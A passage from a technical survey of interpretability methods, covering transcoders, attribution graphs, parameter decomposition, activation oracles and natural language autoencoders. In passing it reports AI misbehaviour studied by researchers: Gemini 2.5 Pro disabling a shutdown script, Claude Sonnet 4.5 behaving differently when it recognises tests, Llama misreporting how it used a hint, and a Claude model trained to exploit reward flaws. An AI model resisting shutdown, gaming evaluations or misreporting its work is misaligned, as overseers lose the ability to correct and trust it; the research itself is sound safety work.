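On Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder's lead over the SAE was smaller, at about four percentage points on both tests. The skip transcoder's extra matrix lowers its prediction loss, but nobody has broken that matrix into interpretable parts.

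### Absorption and splitting return

Transcoders still need a sparsity limit, so the incentive for absorption remains. If an MLP passes on a parent feature and a child feature unchanged, a transcoder can absorb the parent exactly as an SAE does and still reproduce the MLP's output accurately.

In their introduction, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose list reduced absorption among the advantages of transcoders over SAEs, but in their results they report similar absorption in both and describe the measurements as noisy. In their discussion, they say that transcoders can show absorption "just as much as SAEs" because only the training target has changed. They suggest combining transcoders with designs such as the Matryoshka SAE.

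Transcoders, like SAEs, can split features as the dictionary grows. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents on the same small language model. Nearly all the latents were in use at both sizes, and a comparison of their directions indicated that the larger dictionaries had split existing features instead of finding new ones. The units therefore depend on the dictionary size and the number of active latents, which researchers have to choose, as they do with SAEs.

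### Attribution graphs

Researchers mainly use transcoders to trace how a network reaches an answer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced a method for this that uses cross-layer transcoders, and applied it to an 18-layer language model. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones, so a feature that several layers pass along can have one latent instead of a copy in every layer.

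The researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder and run a prompt. As the summary in *Paper of the Day* explains, they hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps at the values they had on that prompt. The effect of one latent on another is then linear, which makes it easy to calculate. For two latents at the same token, the direct effect is

$$a_s\,(w_s \cdot r_t)$$

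where $a_s$ is the first latent's value, $w_s$ is the direction it writes and $r_t$ is the direction the second latent reads. If the value is 2 and the dot product is 0.3, the first latent contributes 0.6 to the second. Similar calculations give the effects that pass through attention from one token to another.

The result is an attribution graph. According to the documentation of the software package *circuit-tracer*, the graph's nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the possible output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, such a graph could show whether latents for Texas lie between those for Dallas and the answer "Austin". Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe how researchers used these graphs in ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on topics such as multi-step reasoning and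 planning. They also describe how several groups have since built their own versions for open models.

Researchers can test a link by changing a latent's value in the original network and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts, which is better evidence than a plausible explanation based on the labels. But the graph applies to only one prompt and takes the attention patterns as given. The replacement is also imperfect. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, the largest cross-layer transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original model on only 50% of prompts. Anthropic says in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

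Bushnaq and colleagues add that an attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them, so the graph alone isn't enough to compute the network's output. Readers also have to decide how much of a graph to ignore. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how a small model closes brackets, using pieces of its weights as the nodes. They drew the main pathway with 14 nodes, but the full graph was far more intricate.

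### Dividing up the weights

A transcoder is a substitute for part of the network, so its latents may describe the substitute better than the network itself. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by dividing up the network's own weights. It aims to write them as a sum of simple components, only a few of which are needed on any one input.

The first method was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes it, APD treats all the network's weights as one long list of numbers and trains a set of components, each a list of the same length, to add up to it. On each input, APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output and keeps only those that contribute most. Training adjusts the components so that the kept ones alone reproduce the network's output. A penalty also keeps each component simple.

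APD has worked only on toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists APD's main problems. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole network, the researcher has to know in advance how many components an input needs, and the gradient-based estimates of each component's contribution are often inaccurate.

Their own method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents:

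$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$, which makes it much smaller than an APD component. A separate small network predicts each subcomponent's importance, $g_c$, on each input, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (needed in full).

Three kinds of loss train the system. Faithfulness is the squared difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents. Minimality penalises high importance values by adding up $|g_c|^p$. For reconstruction, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

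$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the network's output. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. One with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, so the output has to be right whether it is there or not.

The random masks prevent SPD from treating subcomponents as unnecessary just because their effects cancel. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary parts together would count both as unnecessary. With random masks of 0.9 and 0.2, however, they would add 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1 to the output. To avoid this error, SPD has to give both a high importance.

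### What masking does to composition and absorption

Random masking also rules out the nine combined units for coloured shapes, provided that later layers use both the colour and the shape. A subcomponent's response is a dot product with no threshold, so its responses to a blue square and a red circle must have the same sum as its responses to a blue circle and a red square (both pairs contain blue, red, square and circle once). A subcomponent for "blue square" alone would need responses of 1 and 0 to the first pair and 0 and 0 to the second, but these sums differ. Any subcomponent that responds to blue squares must therefore also respond to some other coloured shape, where its importance is supposed to be 0, and masking it there would change the output. An SAE can use the nine combinations because its latents have thresholds.

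Absorption is harder to exclude. In the earlier toy model, the parent f occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child g on another 5%. Let a weight matrix write p for the parent and c for the child. These two pairs of subcomponents add up to the same matrix:

| | Separate | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Parent subcomponent | reads f, writes p | reads f − g, writes p |
| Child subcomponent | reads g, writes c | reads g, writes p + c |
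| Average number needed per input | 0.30 | 0.25 |

When both features are present at strength 1, the absorbed parent subcomponent reads 1 − 1 = 0. Masking it then doesn't change the output, so its importance can be 0, and the minimality loss favours absorption just as an SAE's sparsity penalty does. This advantage largely disappears if the features' strengths vary independently. With a parent at 1 and a child at 0.8, for example, the parent subcomponent reads 0.2 and the output depends on it again. Parameter decomposition should therefore resist absorption better than SAEs do on varied data, but absorption is still possible under its losses.

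### From toy networks to language models

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey first tested SPD on the tiny network that stores five features in two dimensions as a pentagon. They allowed SPD 20 subcomponents. It used five, one for each feature, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The directions matched the true ones with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths were 99.3% of the true lengths, compared with about 90% for APD.

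They then inserted a layer that copies the two dimensions. A transcoder could keep dividing this layer among more and more specialised latents, but SPD used just two subcomponents. SPD's choice of axes is arbitrary, since any two describe the copying equally well.

Even in toy networks, the correct decomposition can be unclear. In another test, a network with 50 neurons computed 100 simple functions. APD had divided the matrix after the neurons into about 100 components, one per function, while SPD treated it as a single component made of 50 subcomponents that work together. Bushnaq and colleagues were at first unsure which to expect, and now think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen setting. But SPD also produced about 100 pieces when they made the minimality loss too strong, so the weight given to that loss partly determines what counts as a unit.

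Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the 2026 successor to SPD, adds masks that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. It also penalises subcomponents that the network needs on many inputs, which discourages one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied VPD to all 24 weight matrices in the layers of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model. It used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 per token.

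The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count) when VPD was given between half and four times this capacity. This is strong evidence against splitting, at least in this model. VPD also found units that cross architectural boundaries. One pair of subcomponents makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the interaction between the two subcomponents eliminated this behaviour in all those heads.

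With just the needed subcomponents switched on, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. VPD balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders when each method used its usual training objective, but not when both used the same one. Its subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder latents once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

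Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents can severely distort the model's output. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging mask, the divergence between the model's original and new predictions was 0.83 (0 would mean no change). After 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every attack, because an attacker can exploit random noise in unused parts, but they can't say how much robustness is enough.

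Parameter decomposition therefore has a clear test of a unit, but no agreed threshold for passing it. The test is that the network's output should be preserved however the other, unneeded units are removed. The researcher also has to decide how to group subcomponents into larger components, and VPD's grouping method has a setting that controls the number of larger components.

A commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worried that VPD relies on each part being needed on few tokens, while the most important circuits, such as one for deception, might be active on many. One of the researchers replied that VPD still found the pair for recent tokens, which is active on almost every token, but admitted that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer that are all used on every token.

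### Larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extended parameter decomposition to larger models with a method called ASPD. ASPD trains the subcomponents together with an SAE on the network's activations, and each SAE latent switches one subcomponent on or off. The active subcomponents must reproduce the output of their own weight matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to travel through all the later layers.

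Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small together, and single matrices in two larger models. They compared the methods by intruder detection, where guessing scores 0.2:

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

In Qwen-3-8B, removing the ASPD subcomponents that most affected one output feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random. The developers of a rival method ran these tests on single matrices and at a fixed sparsity, so VPD might do better with other settings. The results still cast doubt on the claim by VPD's developers that parameter decomposition is "more-or-less ready" for larger models.

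ASPD gets these results by dropping two conditions that distinguished its predecessors. Its subcomponents don't have to add up to the original weights, and the output doesn't have to be preserved under every combination of removals. Cao and colleagues tried adding these conditions and found mixed or negative effects. But without them, nothing prevents composition. An SAE latent can switch on a subcomponent only for blue squares, so the sparsity limit again favours the nine combinations.

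The method has at least one success that doesn't depend on interpretability scores. In GPT-2 small, it recovered parts of a previously mapped circuit that the model uses to predict which of two people receives something. Removing one pair of subcomponents suppressed the attention pattern that earlier work had attributed to that part of the circuit. Elsewhere, the method found a subcomponent for "a token that follows a name" where the circuit seems to need something more specific, such as "a token that follows John", so it is still unclear how finely to divide the units.

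### Features with more than one dimension

Some properties may not fit along a single direction, so *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) extends the definition of a feature to several dimensions. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or occur on separate inputs, and irreducible otherwise. For example, a feature that combines colour and shape is reducible because the two vary independently.

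Days of the week are the standard example of an irreducible feature. Several language models arrange them in a circle, with day k (counting from Monday as 0) at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

A first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0, so the two coordinates are not independent. They also occur on the same inputs, since both are nonzero for most days. Adding one day rotates the point by about 51°, so three such rotations take Saturday to Tuesday. The 2024 paper found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and its experiments showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to add days and months.

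An SAE can reconstruct the circle perfectly with seven latents, one for each day. This is sparser than using the two axes, but the addition depends on the order of the days, which appears only in the angles between the latents. The composition score counts those angles as a fault, and it rises above 0.62, its value for the weekdays, as the circle is divided more finely. Neighbouring directions would have a similarity of 0.97 with 24 latents for the hours of the day, and 0.998 with 100 latents. A redundancy test with a threshold of 0.7 would count neighbouring hours as duplicates.

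*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that real SAEs cover continuous shapes with many local, partly redundant latents, and argues that researchers should treat groups of latents as the units. If a matrix passes on the whole plane containing a circle, parameter decomposition would describe the matrix with two subcomponents, however many points lie on the circle. It would still need a rule for recognising that the two subcomponents belong together.

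For a multidimensional feature, a statistical test of independence and an intervention on the network replace human judgement, though the researcher still has to decide how much dependence makes a feature irreducible, because real data are rarely perfectly independent. The test also uses only the distribution of activations, which Bushnaq and colleagues objected to in SAEs, so the intervention is needed to show that the network uses the feature's shape.

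Even the weekday circle may not represent a continuous quantity. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) measured how strongly small changes in the activations affect the later layers at different points around the circle. The effect was weakest at seven points, centred on the seven days, whereas it should be about equally strong everywhere if the network used the whole circle as a continuous quantity. This suggests that the network treats the days as seven separate states arranged in a circle, although the 2024 paper found that the circles respect a continuous notion of time. If the days are separate states, an SAE's seven latents describe them better than the circle suggested, though the latents still leave out the order.

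## Judging interpretability by predictions and tasks

All the criteria so far require someone to decide how finely to divide a network. Some researchers avoid that decision by judging a method on what it lets people predict or do. On this view, a latent with gaps or a compound meaning is faulty only if it makes a prediction wrong or a task harder.

### Starting from a task

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had already given SAEs a lower priority, also gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal and proposed an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers start with a long-term goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, which the team calls a North Star. Because that goal usually concerns future models, they then choose a proxy task to measure their progress on today's models. For example, if the goal is to detect a model that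 secretly pursues its own aims, the proxy task could be to discover a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

A proxy task doesn't have to be practical. A researcher who claims to understand a mechanism can test that claim by predicting what an intervention will do and then carrying it out.

The team made this change partly because of its experience with SAEs. In 2024 it measured progress mainly by how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody could say how low the error needed to be or what a better score would let people do. The team says it learned far more from testing SAEs on tasks, and it still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

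It also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if that method ignores the network's internals. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

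A proxy task can stop reflecting its real goal once people optimise for it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for differences between the proxy and the goal, and to replace the proxy when they find one. This is hard to do when the goal concerns models that don't exist yet.

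### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. By the team's account, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to make the model act less as if it were being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

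*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes two sources for the steering directions. Some were evaluation-related SAE latents that had become more active late in the model's training. Others came from pairs of contrasting prompts, one stating that the scenario was fictional and the other that it was real. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, steering made the model mention its suspicions of being tested much less often, while misaligned behaviour increased only in some cases. Even then, the model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

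None of this required the researchers to decide whether "being tested" is one feature or several. The DeepMind team would have expected SAEs to give a cleaner direction for such an abstract concept, but says the SAEs did not beat the simple contrast between prompts.

What the 8% means depends on what unit the steering direction represents. The direction might contain part of some concept related to misbehaviour, in which case the intervention could have caused the behaviour it was supposed to reveal. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check. This is the "blue square" problem again, and success on the task can't rule it out.

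### Full understanding as the goal

Leo Gao, who led the work on the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, defends the older aim of fully understanding how neural networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

First, behaviour often fits several explanations, especially if a model may be scheming. Gao compares testing behaviour to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can mislead. A debugger, which displays the program's whole state, quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making.

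The second reason is that future AI may differ greatly from current models. Someone who repairs software by changing settings until it works can't predict when it will break again. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

On this view, a unit can be worth finding even if it has no immediate use. Gao's example is a method for training small language models with very few connections between their parts. In 2022, researchers had explained how GPT-2 Small predicts which of two people receives something, using more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Their explanation left out the MLPs. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The comparison is uneven because the sparse models were trained to be easy to understand,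 and Gao accepts that the method can't scale to the largest models. But a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1 might reveal recurring patterns that would help researchers understand GPT-2.

Gao also argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured. One could replace a network's activations with values predicted from written explanations of its features, and check whether the network still performs as well. One could also test whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

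The first test could detect absorption, which most interpretability scores miss. In the toy model, when parent and child are both present, the parent latent's description predicts a value of 1, but the actual value is 0. The child latent already adds f + g, so using the predicted value adds a second f. The reconstruction becomes 2f + g, with a squared error of 1, whereas separate latents would give no error. The test wouldn't detect composition, because the description "blue square" correctly predicts when a combined latent fires.

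A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible. No person can hold all the detail in a large model, and a perfect answer to even one question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong. Approximate arguments are also difficult, because networks can compensate when researchers remove a part. If the aim is only a reasonably good answer, the commenter sees little difference between that approach and pragmatic interpretability.

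Another commenter replies that training a model against a warning signal encourages it to hide whatever triggers the signal, whereas deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause. Gao concedes that the project may fail but defends it as a large risk that could bring a large benefit.

A related objection to the DeepMind proposal is that scientific breakthroughs often come from curiosity and that nobody could have planned them around a use. The team agrees that some researchers should work this way, but thinks too many already do. It suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task that the findings help with. Two weeks could be too short for units that depend on one another, because a single correctly identified component may be useless until researchers have found the others in its circuit.

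### Training a model to explain another model

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt argues that both sides miss something. Pragmatic work pays too little attention to how networks combine simple parts, while the ambitious programme is indirect and possibly unachievable. Steinhardt would instead train AI systems to interpret other models, using tasks with answers that a computer can check. Three recent methods take this approach, although they produce different things:

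| | Output | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive concept decoder | a short list of active concepts, and answers based on it | predicting the text that comes next, then answering questions about the model |
| Activation oracle | an answer to a question about the activations | giving known answers and predicting nearby text |
| Natural language autoencoder | a description in ordinary prose | rebuilding the original activation from the description |

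### Predictive concept decoders

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) keeps a dictionary but uses it for a different purpose. The encoder works like that of a TopK SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. It has 32,768 latents, called concepts, of which 16 are active at a time. The decoder, a second copy of Llama, receives only the active concepts.

Training divides web text into passages of 48 tokens. Llama reads the first 32, and the encoder converts its activations on tokens 17 to 32 into concepts. The decoder must then predict the last 16 tokens $s_1, \dots, s_{16}$ from the concepts c and the tokens before each one:

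$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, c)$$

The decoder never receives the first 32 tokens, so any useful information about them has to pass through the concepts. In a second stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as the user's marital status. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions.

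The units that were easiest to read were not the best for this task. With enough training data, ordinary SAEs with 50 active latents had higher automated interpretability scores than the concepts. When the researchers added a known concept's direction to Llama's activations, the SAE dictionary also contained more latents with directly relevant descriptions. Yet a decoder trained on the latents of their best SAE was poor at answering questions about users.

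This fits Steinhardt's view that sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. But a limit of 16 concepts still rewards merging several features into one, and the decoder can infer much of what a merged concept implies. Steinhardt suggests replacing the flat list with a structure such as a logical formula, which could record how simpler concepts combine.

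One experiment tested whether the concepts could explain why Llama often wrongly answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts Llama was processing, and about 30% of the answers mentioned times and dates. Date-related concepts were among the most active on over 90% of the questions. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing Llama's date-related neurons corrected the error, so there is independent evidence that the network uses the concept in this case.

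The evidence is weaker for another of the decoder's explanations. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually gives the user's safety as the reason, but about half of the decoder's answers gave legal liability. On 48 of 50 requests, one of the most active concepts had a description that included "legal or formal contexts". That description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many harmless requests too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly test why Llama refused.

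They argue more generally that an assistant's "competence implies understanding", because it couldn't succeed without learning something true about the model's internal structure. However, most of the training rewards the decoder for predicting the actual web text, regardless of what Llama would have predicted, so a concept can help the decoder even if Llama doesn't use it. The researchers also tried rewarding the decoder for matching Llama's predictions, but the results were slightly worse.

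A decoder may also answer correctly by recovering the text that produced the activations, which researchers call text inversion. In another test, Huang and colleagues asked Llama for a large prime number and included the answer in the message as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, its reply tended to describe a clever calculation it had not done, while their decoders often revealed the hint. Llama could not have answered without the hint, so the decoders were right. But the activations came from the message that contained the hint, so the decoders could have recovered it from that text without detecting that Llama used it.

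### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations together with a question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study and reserve places in its prompt for the activations. If v is an activation from the model and h is what the oracle has at that place after its second layer, they replace h with

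$$h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The added vector always has the same length as h, so the oracle can handle activations from different layers and sources.

The researchers train the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about hidden instructions that the model received, and others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. In the third kind, the oracle receives the activations for up to 20 tokens and has to predict the tokens before or after them. This task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

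Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle can reveal something that isn't in the text. They used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained by other researchers to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had received activations only from the original Gemma, but it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On two of three tests of secret-keeping, oracles matched or beat the best methods that don't use activations. Those methods are very simple, such as having the model complete a sentence that begins "The secret is".

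The oracle was still wrong 79% of the time on the secret words. Karvonen and colleagues note that oracles often guess incorrectly and answer even when they have little basis for it, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. They also accept that an oracle's answer, unlike a circuit, doesn't give researchers a mechanism whose steps they can test. They see this as the tradeoff for a tool that answers ordinary questions and needs no adjustment for each new task.

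In a second experiment, Karvonen and colleagues addressed text inversion by training models on facts about 100 fictional people. They then gave the models only a person's name and asked the oracle for facts such as that person's favourite food or sport. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The prompt didn't contain these facts, so the oracles must have recovered something other than its text, although not reliably.

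*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that text inversion remains a problem for evaluating oracles. It proposes several changes to training, including better conversations, text written by the model itself, and activations from several layers and tokens at once. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles trained on activations from either the original model or versions with a secret word, with everything else held fixed. Some of these oracles develop blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

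### Natural language autoencoders

The third method returns to the SAE's original objective but replaces latents with prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The verbaliser V turns an activation h into a description of a few hundred words, and the reconstructor R turns that description back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

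$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The verbaliser can use any words, whereas an SAE is limited to a fixed dictionary. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, and some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers now first train both copies on summaries, written by Claude, of what a model might be thinking about while reading a text. After this step, the method explains about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, reordered them or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so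 most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The main practical test in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, which gave it dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to discover the common reason behind these habits. Without access to the target's training data, agents with the new method succeeded 12–15% of the time. Agents without the method succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAE latents revealed individual habits, including the one about chocolate, but not what connected them.

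Someone who wants the reason for a model's behaviour may therefore learn more from a sentence than from a set of clean latents. But the comparison favours the verbaliser, which started as a copy of the target and so already contained the target's knowledge of the supposed flaws. Its descriptions may have come from that knowledge instead of from the activations. Text search, a simpler method, also did well in one version of the game, where agents could search only the text from the first stage of the target's training, which included the documents describing the flaws. In that version, the verbaliser's descriptions provided no benefit over search alone.

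Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't express. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% of problems on a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. These rates depend heavily on the number of points sampled. If the descriptions were independent, only 0.6% of them would need to mention a test to produce the 26% rate. The researchers accept that the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested, and use them only for comparisons.

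Those comparisons mostly came out as predicted. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measured rate, and steering it away lowered the rate. More realistic prompts also tended to lower it. These results are better evidence than a plausible description, because the measured rate might not have changed.

Researchers could instead ask an activation oracle directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders, to reduce the effect of wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles of their own, rephrasing a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. They also argue that a question gives the oracle a cue to guess from, so an unprompted mention of a test in the oracle's description is stronger evidence.

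### Accurate reconstruction from false descriptions

Descriptions produced by natural language autoencoders often contain false claims about the input text. One description of a poem mentioned a white jacket that wasn't in the poem. In the Claude Opus 4.6 version, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. People can check these claims against the text, which isn't possible for claims about the model's internal reasoning.

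Researchers in the MATS training programme tested how far reconstruction depends on truth. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's usual summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made implausible. The final results were:

| | Usual summaries | Implausible summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims about the text | 7.6% | 0.7% |

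Even with the usual summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as reconstruction improved. One likely reason is that descriptions tend to quote the last word of the text correctly, which helps reconstruction a lot. False claims may also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn to use.

The experiment used one small model and a small dataset, and the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 were much more accurate. But that version explained less of the variance (0.61), so a higher reconstruction score doesn't mean the descriptions are more accurate. SAEs can also reconstruct activations well while learning the wrong directions.

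Training does remove some falsehoods. When the MATS researchers added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the verbaliser at first repeated it but dropped it completely within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same in every description, so it took up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more likely to be true, and confirming important findings by other means. They also call the verbaliser a black box, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a statement or whether the verbaliser added its own inference.

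In one case they used SAE features to confirm what the descriptions suggested. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than the feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output.
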